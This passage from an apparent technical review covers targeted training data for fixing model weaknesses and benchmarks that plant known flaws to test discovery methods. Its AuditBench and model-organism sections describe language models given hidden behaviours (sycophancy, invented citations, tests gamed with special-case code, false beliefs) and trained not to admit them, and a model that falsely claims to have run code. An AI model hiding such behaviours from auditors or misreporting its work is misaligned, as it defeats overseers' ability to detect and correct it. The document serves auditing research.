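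Both teams that used a stronger model to write examples also filtered them. Hashmi and colleagues started from questions that their model had got wrong and whose answers they trusted. The stronger model could add an explanation, reword the question or write a harder one whose answer is visible in the image. It then had to answer several times from the image alone and give the same answer each time. EvoSyn runs each solution in a simulated environment and keeps only tasks whose solution succeeds. These filters remove many bad examples, but they also remove questions that the stronger model cannot solve, so the resulting data may have the fewest examples of the hardest problems.

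### Dividing a budget between slices

A developer with several weak slices has to decide how much data to get for each. Slice Tuner, a system that Tae and Whang presented in 2021, bases this decision on learning curves, which describe how a model's loss falls as its training data grow. It estimates a curve for each slice by training on different amounts of data and fitting

loss = b · n^(−a),

where n is the number of examples, b sets the height of the curve and a sets how quickly it falls. Slice Tuner then looks for the purchases that reduce the losses most within the budget. It can add a penalty for slices whose loss is above average, and the user decides how much that penalty counts.

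Suppose a model has trained on 500 night-time photographs and 5,000 others, and both slices follow the curve 2n^(−0.3). The developer can afford 1,000 more photographs, and 4% of the photographs in everyday use are taken at night:

| Where the 1,000 go | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in the slice | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time | 0.310 | 0.223 | 0.087 | 0.0035 |
| Other | 0.155 | 0.147 | 0.008 | 0.0079 |

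The new photographs would improve the night-time slice about ten times as much as the other slice, but the average over everyday use improves more than twice as much if they go to the other slice. To lower the average loss as far as possible, the developer should buy about 980 ordinary photographs and 20 night-time ones. To help the worst group, all 1,000 should be night-time photographs, though the loss at night would still be well above the loss on the rest.

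The answer would change if night-time photographs made up more than about 9% of use, because gathering all 1,000 at night would then also lower the average loss more. It also depends on price. If a night-time photograph cost three times as much as an ordinary one, the same money would buy only 333 of them and lower the loss at night by 0.044.

Learning curves also show how much data large improvements require. On this curve, doubling the data lowers the loss by only 19%, and halving the loss takes ten times as much data. Real curves usually level off before the loss reaches zero, for example because some labels are wrong or some images lack the necessary information. If training on all of a slice's data gives about the same loss as training on half of it, more data of the same kind will probably help little.

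Curves are hardest to fit for the slices that most need them, because those slices have few examples. Adding data to one slice can also change the curves for others. Photographs taken at dusk may help with both the daytime and night-time slices, while adding many night-time photographs could make the model worse in daylight. Slice Tuner therefore collects data in batches and updates the curves as it goes.

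Most automated loops simply send more data to the slices with the most errors. This can badly misallocate data. A slice with a 60% error rate caused by unreadable scans would receive more data than a slice whose 30% error rate would fall quickly with a few hundred examples.

### Moving the data towards measured gaps

EvoSyn mainly follows the simpler rule, but it can also change how it describes the gaps. Yang and colleagues tested it on agents that handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and on agents that operate a car's functions. The target in most experiments was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

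The system keeps a list of properties that it can control in a task, such as the kind of request or the way the agent has to use its tools. Each round works as follows:

1. A language model divides the round's tasks between combinations of these properties.
2. Other models plan the tasks, write them and solve them. The system usually starts with 1,200 to 1,500 proposals and keeps those whose solutions work.
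3. The target trains on all the tasks accepted so far and then takes a diagnostic test, which is separate from the final one.
4. A language model reads the results and moves the next round's tasks towards properties on which the target is weak or has had little practice. If no property on the list describes the weakness, it can add one.

After the first round on the car tasks, the target model failed 92% of tasks that required five or more changes to the car's settings. EvoSyn could control the type of action in a task but not the number of changes, so it added that number to the properties it controlled. In the second round, it raised the share of tasks with several changes from 23% to 57%, and success on those tasks rose from 43% to 69%. Tasks that required several look-ups were now a major weakness. EvoSyn added the number of look-ups as well and raised the share of tasks with several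 look-ups from 6% to 86%, and success on those tasks rose from 41% to about 62%. Some of this improvement may be selection error, because EvoSyn chose these groups of tasks for their low scores.

With EvoSyn, overall success on the car tasks rose from 60.7% after the first round to 65.5% and then 72.6%. A version with a fixed plan started from the same first round and reached 62.7% and then 61.3%. Both versions could propose the same number of tasks, but EvoSyn ended up with 1,996 accepted examples and the fixed plan with 1,287. More data may explain part of the difference, although the fixed plan's last batch did not improve success. In equal amounts of data, EvoSyn's examples contained 32% more distinct sequences of actions, but Yang and colleagues do not report success rates for equal amounts. They also give inconsistent gains for the two later rounds, 4.8 and 7.1 points in one table and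 2.0 and 12.0 in another.

To find out whether the test results were necessary, Yang and colleagues asked a language model to suggest new properties without giving it those results. Its six suggestions included reasoning about time, but not the number of changes or look-ups. They scored this as zero out of six, compared with two out of two for the version that was given the failures. The scoring is circular, because a suggestion counts as correct only if it matches a property that EvoSyn adopted, and those properties came from the version that was given the failures. A fairer test would also have trained the target on tasks built around the six suggestions.

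The choice of model to write the tasks made a larger difference than the feedback. Without any training, Qwen3-8B succeeded on an average of 39.4% of tasks across the four areas. With training, it reached:

| Model that wrote the tasks | After round 1 | After the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.8% |

The later rounds, which used the target's results, added 4.7 to 6.9 points. Replacing the weakest writer with the strongest added 16.6 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, 31.5 of the 38.4 points gained came from the first round, before the system had diagnosed anything. EvoSyn's final score was 13.3 points above the best competing method, but it already had almost half of that lead after the first round.

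### Comparing with the same amount of ordinary data

A model usually improves when it is trained on data that targets its weaknesses, but it might have improved just as much with any other data. To find out whether identifying the weaknesses helped, a developer can train a second copy of the model on an equal amount of randomly chosen data.

Hashmi and colleagues ran this comparison. For the diagnosis, they had the model answer every question in its training pool and kept the ones it got wrong if the reference answer was reliable. These questions determined what to repair, while the discovery agent's catalogue of weaknesses determined what kind of new examples to write. For instance, the catalogue's entry on reading numbers started as a general note about prices, times and codes, but by the end listed specific mistakes, such as dropping a percent sign and reading "35%" as "39".

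The team then trained specialist copies of the model on data aimed at these weaknesses and other copies on random data of the same size. These are the scores of the best copy of each kind:

| Model | Documents | Perception | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| After random data | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| After targeted data | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |

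Only document reading improved substantially. In the other areas, the targeted copy scored within 0.2 points of the model before the repair. Merging the specialists raised the document score further, to 73.4.

The repair also accounts for only 1.0 of the 7.4 points that VisionPsy-Nano gained across 17 benchmarks. Before the team made the diagnosis, broad training had added 5.1 points and further training on skills that phone users need had added 1.3.

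The repair data did not follow the catalogue closely either. Geometry was one of the 13 original entries, but the discovery agent never aimed a probe at it. The repair data still included about 116,000 geometry questions from a public dataset among its 1.73 million new examples. The 300 rounds of probing did not justify including them, though the model's mistakes on its training questions may have.

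Liu and colleagues report larger gains from AuditDM. In one experiment, they trained PaliGemma2-3B separately for each of eight tasks, adding one generated example for every original one. Its score rose from 54.0 to 63.8 on charts and from 76.0 to 85.3 on diagrams, where a model nine times its size scored 84.6. But the comparison model trained only on the original examples, about half as much data, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from targeting the model's weaknesses.

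The AuditDM experiment with Gemma3-4B had a better control. The team collected 1.3 million images, trained an auditor to find the model's weaknesses, and trained the model on the resulting questions and images. The team then repeated the process with the improved model. For the control, they trained another copy of Gemma3-4B on the same original images, and an ordinary Gemma3-4B wrote questions for the images that had none. On the seven benchmarks with percentage scores, AuditDM raised the average by 5.6 points and the control raised it by 0.9. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the model scored 67.6 before this training, 69.6 with the control and 75.0 with AuditDM.

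This is good evidence that AuditDM's data were better, but targeting the model's failures was not the only way they differed from the control data. They also included generated and edited images, which the control lacked. Their labels seem to rely on agreement among several other models, so Gemma3-4B may have learned partly from more capable models. A stricter control would use an untrained auditor to generate the same number of images and questions, and label them in the same way.

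### Testing on questions from another source

A repaired model may do well on a test only because the test resembles its new training data. The risk is higher when the same search supplies both. For example, a search might find that a model miscounts the pages from 12 to 30 and generate ten variants of the question. A random split could put seven in the training data and three in the test. The model might then learn to answer questions about page ranges without getting better at related problems, such as counting fence posts.

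Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they used ProbeLLM's findings to train two models. They mixed questions a model had failed with ones it had answered correctly, to keep it from forgetting what it could already do. The model attempted each question eight times and received a reward of 1 for each answer that GPT-5.2 judged correct. They varied the number of training questions and tested the models on hard questions that ProbeLLM had also found.

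Both models improved, and the gains grew until the training set reached 150 to 200 questions, then levelled off and fell slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained many similar failures and taught the models narrow patterns. This would fit with the fact that ProbeLLM often generates question variants, and it suggests that 200 questions from many failure modes might help more than 1,000 from a few. But they describe no comparison with random questions, so the gains may have come simply from extra training.

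Wrong reference answers could have contributed to the slip. Human reviewers rated about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers as correct. If the other 6% are wrong and a model fails 40% of all questions, up to 15% of its recorded failures could come from wrong references. Training on those failures would reward the model for wrong answers.

A better test would keep each original question and all its variants on the same side of the split. An even better one would take its questions from people or documents that played no part in the search. Yang and colleagues diagnosed weaknesses with a separate set of tasks and kept the benchmarks' official tasks for the final test. The test tasks therefore did not come from EvoSyn's generator, although they ran in the same simulated environments as the generated tasks.

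Public benchmarks also provide questions from another source, but only if they have not leaked into the training data. Hashmi and colleagues compared a compact fingerprint of every training image with those of the test images and removed exact or near matches. They found 5,741 such images in a large public collection, which appeared in more than 35,000 training examples. SEEDBench alone accounted for 4,463 overlaps. Liu and colleagues also used public collections for Gemma3-4B, but they describe no such check.

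Removing copies of test examples from the repair data does not make a test fully independent. The repair data for VisionPsy-Nano included about 18,000 examples from ChartQA, which was also one of the 17 benchmarks. The test charts were different, but the charts and questions had a familiar style. A developer who wants to know whether users will get better answers about charts should also test the model on charts from users.

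### Checking for losses elsewhere

Training a model to fix a weakness can damage skills that the new data do not cover. Hashmi and colleagues measured this in the stage before the diagnosis, when they trained the model on skills for phone users. Training on only the new data raised its instruction-following score from 51.5 to 58.8, but lowered its document score from 71.3 to 61.8 and its perception score from 60.9 to 54.1. When they mixed the earlier training data back in and adjusted how quickly each part of the model learned, the instruction-following score rose to 65.3 and the other scores stayed within a point of their original values. For the later repair, they mixed in 2 million earlier examples.

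A model can get worse in ways that even a broad set of benchmarks misses. While VisionPsy-Nano's average score rose, the model became more likely to repeat the same phrase until it reached its length limit. Most of the 17 benchmarks require only short answers, so the repetition didn't show up in the scores. On 395 prompts that call for long answers, the original model repeated itself this way on four and the repaired model on 17.

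When the model got stuck on a prompt, it could often answer properly on another attempt, so more examples of correct answers would probably not have helped. The team therefore collected pairs of its answers to the same prompt, one that ended normally and one that got stuck, and trained it to prefer the normal one. After this and a round of safety training, it got stuck on one of the 395 prompts, and its average benchmark score stayed the same.

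The other studies ran narrower checks. Huang and colleagues tested their retrained models on unused questions from the original benchmarks, and performance stayed stable. With AuditDM, Gemma3-4B improved on all eight benchmarks, while the control trained on the same images got worse on three. The main EvoSyn results cover only the kinds of task the agent had practised, so they do not show whether an agent that got better at changing flights became worse at other tasks, such as writing an email.

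## Measuring discovery methods on models with known flaws

Developers can test and repair every weakness that a search reports and still not know how many it missed. Measuring recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds, requires a full list of them, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary model. Plumb and colleagues point out that making one for an image classifier would mean checking every describable group of images in the data.

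A partial list of a model's weaknesses can give a misleading measure of how well a tool finds them. Suppose experts know of ten weaknesses in a model and a tool finds eight of them, so its recall appears to be 80%. If the model has 40 other weaknesses and the tool finds only four of those, its true recall is 24%. The known weaknesses may well be easier to find, since someone has already found them. A partial list also distorts precision, because a correct report of an unlisted weakness counts as a false alarm. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in programs, likewise notes that an agent gets no credit for a genuine defect missing from the list.

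To test a discovery method, researchers plant flaws in models. They train or alter a model so that it fails in a known way, check that it does, and run the method without revealing the flaw. Recall is the share of planted flaws that the method finds. Researchers also run the method on models with no planted flaws, called clean controls, to measure how often it reports problems anyway.

### Matching a report to a planted flaw

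A reported group rarely contains exactly the same inputs as the planted one, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a match. With R for the reported group and P for the planted one, Plumb and colleagues measure

precision = |R ∩ P| / |R| and coverage = |R ∩ P| / |P|.

In this evaluation, several reports can cover a flaw together, because a developer who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the model performs poorly on zebras.

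The Jaccard index combines both kinds of mismatch in one number, the overlap divided by everything in either group:

J = |R ∩ P| / |R ∪ P|

Suppose the planted flaw affects 400 night-time photographs, and a tool reports a group of 500 photographs that includes 300 of them. Precision is 60% (300/500), coverage, or recall, is 75% (300/400), and the Jaccard index is 0.5 (300/600). This report would fail a rule that required 80% precision and coverage, but just pass one that required a Jaccard index of 0.5. It could also get a perfect score on precision-at-10, a common measure, if the ten photographs the tool ranked highest were all among the 300. Zhang and colleagues, who built GH-ESD, explain that earlier studies mostly used precision-at-k because recall is so sensitive to the matching rule.

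If a method describes a flaw in words, there may be no group of inputs to compare. A language model then usually judges whether the description matches the planted flaw.

### Domino's benchmark

To test Domino, which clusters inputs by appearance and type of error, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case has a dataset, a model and at least one known weak slice. They created the slices in three ways:

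- *Rare examples:* a subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class.
- *A misleading correlation:* the correct answer tends to occur together with another feature, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains.
- *Wrong labels:* 1–30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

The team trained a model on each dataset and kept the case only if the chosen slice was weak by their ten-point margin. A trained model may have other weak slices, and a tool that found one of those would get no credit. So they also simulated models by generating predictions with extra errors in the chosen slice and random errors elsewhere.

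Every model in the test had a weak slice, but Domino found only 36% of these slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. For misleading correlations in photographs, however, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that sorts images only by their true label and the model's prediction. This may be because such correlations produce one main type of error. For example, if a model uses the sky to recognise birds, many of its false alarms will be pictures of empty skies.

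*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* later used this benchmark to compare four methods, including its own, MCSD, which looks for inputs that have high losses and are close neighbours in an embedding space. These are the precision-at-10 scores:

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
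| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot, which clusters images on a two-dimensional map, came last for all three kinds of flaw. On the next benchmark, it came first.

### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to produce models whose blind spots are all known. It generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a classifier to recognise whether a picture contains a square. To create a blind spot, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, it gives every training picture of that kind the wrong label. The resulting models were almost always wrong inside their blind spots and about 99% accurate outside them, so they could have few other weaknesses.

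The team tested four methods on 100 such models, each with one to three blind spots. A blind spot counted as found if reported groups with at least 80% precision covered at least 80% of it. The team then ran a similar test on real photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%:

| Method | Blind spots found (shapes) | False reports (shapes) | Blind spots found (photographs) |
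|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow, an older method based on decision trees | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false-report figures leave out models for which a method found nothing, so they may be too low.

Because SpotCheck varied the blind spots at random, it could also show what made them harder to find:

- *Number:* every method found a smaller share when a model had more blind spots. Many failures happened because a method merged several blind spots into one group.
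- *Specificity:* all the methods except Spotlight found fewer of the blind spots that were defined by more features, which are also rarer.
- *Type of feature:* all the methods did worse when a blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Methods that used an outside model's embeddings were more sensitive to the type of feature than those that used the target's own.
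- *Settings:* two settings of Spotlight had almost the same average score but were good at finding different blind spots. A developer with an ordinary model would have no list of blind spots to tune the settings on.

Planting flaws was less reliable in the photograph test. In one set-up, a model had to recognise animals, and its training data had wrong labels for zebras and for elephants with people. Only 65 of 90 models learned all their intended blind spots, and Plumb and colleagues excluded the rest so that no method lost points for missing a flaw that did not exist. Models also learned specific blind spots less often when the team tried to plant several at once. This mixed up the effects of number and specificity, so the team ran further tests that varied one and held the other fixed, and found both effects again.

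All four methods found far fewer blind spots in photographs, even with the easier thresholds. Domino also overtook Spotlight, partly because its CLIP embeddings suit photographs better than drawings of shapes. The team could not count false reports for photographs, because a report that matched no planted flaw might describe a natural one.

### Vision models with a known dependence

Li and colleagues built 130 vision models to test whether their self-reflective agent could describe a flaw in words. Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that detects a particular feature. For example, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives a bird its normal score on a beach and a lower score elsewhere. The 18 kinds of dependence include colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. The researchers can adjust the strength of the dependence.

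The researchers scored each description by repeating the agent's own check on 20 new images and counting how many of the predicted high and low scores were correct. The agent's descriptions became more predictive as it revised them, and beat those of simpler methods. GPT-4 also compared the descriptions with the true dependence. When the dependence was strong, GPT-4 preferred the agent's description to a competitor's about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would indicate a tie.

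The agent did worse on weaker dependences. It also did worse on unexpected ones, such as an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men, probably because the language model behind it tended to propose more familiar biases. Five models gave a high score only when two features appeared together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The agent found both features in four of them, while MAIA, the earlier agent it builds on, found both in none.

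### A blinded audit of clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, included clean models in their test. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on patient records from a large stroke trial. For each kind, one model predicted death within six months and another predicted death or dependency at six months, making eight clean models. They then made 24 flawed models by copying each clean model three times and planting a different kind of flaw in each copy.

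The models express a risk p as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and subtracting 1 lowers the risk to 27%. If f(x) is the clean model's output for patient x, the flawed copy returns f(x) + δ(x), where δ takes one of three forms:

- *Underpredicted subgroup:* δ = −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being at least 80 and having a particular type of stroke. These subgroups held 6–13% of the patients.
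- *Reversed risk factor:* δ = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with one factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness used to raise the log-odds by 1, it now lowers them by 1.
- *Implausible step:* δ = +1 or −1 above an arbitrary cut-off, such as 24 hours since the stroke.

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only invent patients and see the model's prediction for each. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were clean. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws, but did list exactly these three kinds of problem to look for.

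Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before training any models, and a program applied them. A reported subgroup had to have a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 with the planted one and a stated shift of −0.5 or lower. A reported reversal had to name the right factor, and a reported step had to name the right input, direction and approximate cut-off. Before the first run, they noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the code that added the flaw, and they fixed this. They also kept a record of every tool call and found no attempts in these runs to look inside the model.

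GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%, and listed it first in 68 of them. The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the result amounts to 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed the smallest reversal, where the factor had raised the log-odds by 0.29 on average in the clean model, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors.

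A purpose-written script that also used only predictions found all 24 flaws. It had a separate search for each of the three kinds of flaw, which were known when it was written. It also had a list of ten established risk factors with their known directions, so it only had to check whether any of them had the wrong sign. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge and choose its own search procedure. An early version of the script found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated data, and Liu and Yang improved it before the audit. The script found only one more flaw than GPT-6 Astra, which is too small a difference to show that it is better at finding them. But it costs less to run, and a developer looking for known kinds of flaw may not need a language model.

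### The other reports in the clinical audit

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 655, or 60%, failed a check that the researchers had fixed beforehand, although they had expected at most 10% to fail. For steps and subgroups, the check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds in the reported direction. For a supposedly reversed risk factor, the average effect had to have the wrong sign. Liu and Yang later sorted the failed reports by what the model actually did:

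| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described real but small effects. Nearly all of these were steps in the predictions of the two kinds of model built from decision trees. Such models split each input at cut-offs, so their predictions change in steps even when nobody has planted a flaw. The auditor measured individual steps and reported them as problems. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 50% to about 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05, so a report could be true and still not be worth a clinician's time.

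Another 164 reports, or 15% of the checkable ones, described something that the researchers could not find in the model. Reports of a wrong direction were the least reliable, since 55% of them fell into this group. Only 22 wrong-direction reports passed the check, one more than the 21 runs in which the auditor found a planted reversal.

On the clean models, the auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. The first problem listed passed the check in only six runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. The order of the list is therefore a good guide only if the model has a serious flaw. If one model in ten had a flaw like the planted ones and the auditor behaved as it did here, such flaws would make up only about 11% of the problems at the top of its lists.

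Liu and Yang also had the auditor write a formula that imitated each model and list relationships that doctors would not expect. The formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula fitted by an analyst. But only 11% of the 601 unexpected relationships it listed for the clean models held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs and 28% of a shorter list from a standard statistical scan. When the researchers kept only relationships that also held in the training data, the two lists were about equal, at 33% and 30%. The auditor had described the models accurately, but much of what it described was noise the models had learned.

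### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, in which the agent does not know what kind of flaw to expect. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some are ordinary failures, such as inventing citations on AI safety, agreeing with users who are wrong, or writing programs that work only on the given test cases. Others are preferences, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

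The team trained the models either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour. They applied all four combinations to each of 14 behaviours, which produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to a model, wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A language model judged whether any guess was correct. The team compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set.

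With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. One tool let it give the target the opening of a text to continue, without the usual chat format, which can bring out material from training. This tool made no difference when the agent had to write the openings itself, but when a second model wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time, success rose to 58.0%, the best result for any tool.

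The team also tested tools without the agent, for example by giving their output on fixed prompts to a model and asking it to guess the behaviour. Tools that produced good evidence in these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers describe three reasons:

- *The agent did not use the tool.* In two-thirds of the runs with the basic text-continuation tool, it never called it.
- *The tool distracted it.* One tool altered the target's internal computation to make it more honest, but the target often confessed to faults it did not have. Success fell to 22.3%.
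- *The agent did not understand the evidence.* For the model that wrote programs for specific test cases, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent kept asking general questions about coding.

Developers therefore need to test a tool with the agent that will use it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might narrow this gap.

The agent's success rate also varied greatly with how the team planted a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group had learned the behaviours from documents and the hardest from conversations, and the two groups had also received different training against confessing to them.

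AuditBench's scoring is generous because an agent gets full credit even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. But it is strict about which behaviours count. The team did not remove Llama's existing quirks, and an agent gets no credit for finding one of those instead of the planted behaviour. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not test what an agent would report about a model without one.

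### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

High recall on planted flaws says little about natural ones if the planted flaws are easier to find. They may be larger, simpler or closer to what the auditor expects. Researchers can vary the size of the flaws, leave their kind unannounced and include clean models, but none of these five benchmarks does all three:

| Benchmark | Flaws of graded size | Kind of flaw unannounced | Clean models |
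|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's benchmark | Yes | No | No |
| SpotCheck | No | No | No |
| Vision models with a known dependence | Yes | Partly | No |
| Clinical audit | No | No | Yes |
| AuditBench | No | Yes | No |

Size matters most in the clinical audit. Its planted steps changed the log-odds by 1, while the small natural steps had a median size of 0.15, so a 96% success rate does not tell us how often GPT-6 Astra would find a flaw of, say, 0.3. With graded flaws, researchers could report the size at which a method begins to fail. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a simple way to adjust a flaw that training has put into a model:

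new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

As q increases from 0 to 1, the model changes from the original to one with the full flaw. The researchers used q to make flawed models more realistic, but it could also produce a series of flaws from faint to obvious.

Most benchmarks plant only one flaw in each model, but SpotCheck found that methods do worse when a model has several. It varied the number and specificity of its blind spots, but not their severity, since its models failed on almost all the inputs inside them.

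Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of. Domino's benchmark defines its slices by labels that already exist in the data, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* objects that this may overlook patterns no label captures. Although researchers still chose the flaws in both cases, AuditBench reduces the problem by not telling the agent what kinds of behaviour were planted, and Li and colleagues reduce it by including dependences that contradict common biases.

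Testing on a natural weakness already found by other means avoids this problem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used one in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour but let only a small share of the parameters change, because they expected a model to learn more easily what it already tends to do. Changing 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for invented code runs and none for the other two behaviours. The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can test for a suspected weakness but not find an unsuspected one. Natural weaknesses also can't be used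 to measure recall, since nobody knows how many others the model has.

Planting a flaw in a model can leave traces that a natural flaw would not have, which makes the planted flaw unrealistically easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes language models trained on documents written to teach them false facts. An auditor could often discover the false fact by asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs", because the documents had described the fact as surprising.

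In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how the method of planting a habit affects whether tools can find it. They used several methods to plant the same harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations, and adjusted the training so that each version showed the habit about equally often. The success of tools that read a model's internal activity still varied widely between versions. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise, than when they added them afterwards.

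Planting a flaw can also damage a model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues found that one released set of flawed models scored only 86% as well as the original model on a test of general conversation. When they retrained these models with less damage, one tool for reading internal activity became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models that improved most. Planted flaws are therefore not always too easy to find, and researchers should check a model's general abilities as well as the flaw. The flaws in the clinical audit and in Li and colleagues' vision models avoid both problems because they are outside the trained model, but they cannot be used to test tools that examine its internal activity.

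An auditor can also raise its recall simply by reporting more flaws, so clean controls, which are cases without flaws, are used to count its false alarms. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested whether four language models could spot rigged tests of trading strategies on past data. Three of them caught every rigged test. On 48 honest tests, each model raised between 0 and 38 false alarms, so recall alone would not have shown the largest difference between the models.

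The controls also have to be free of anything the auditor is meant to report. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), researchers read every flag that an AI auditor raised on supposedly clean items and found that some of the items had real faults. Liu and Yang's clean models also contained small steps that nobody had planted. Counting every report on these models as false would have overstated the auditor's error rate, so the researchers checked each report against the model.
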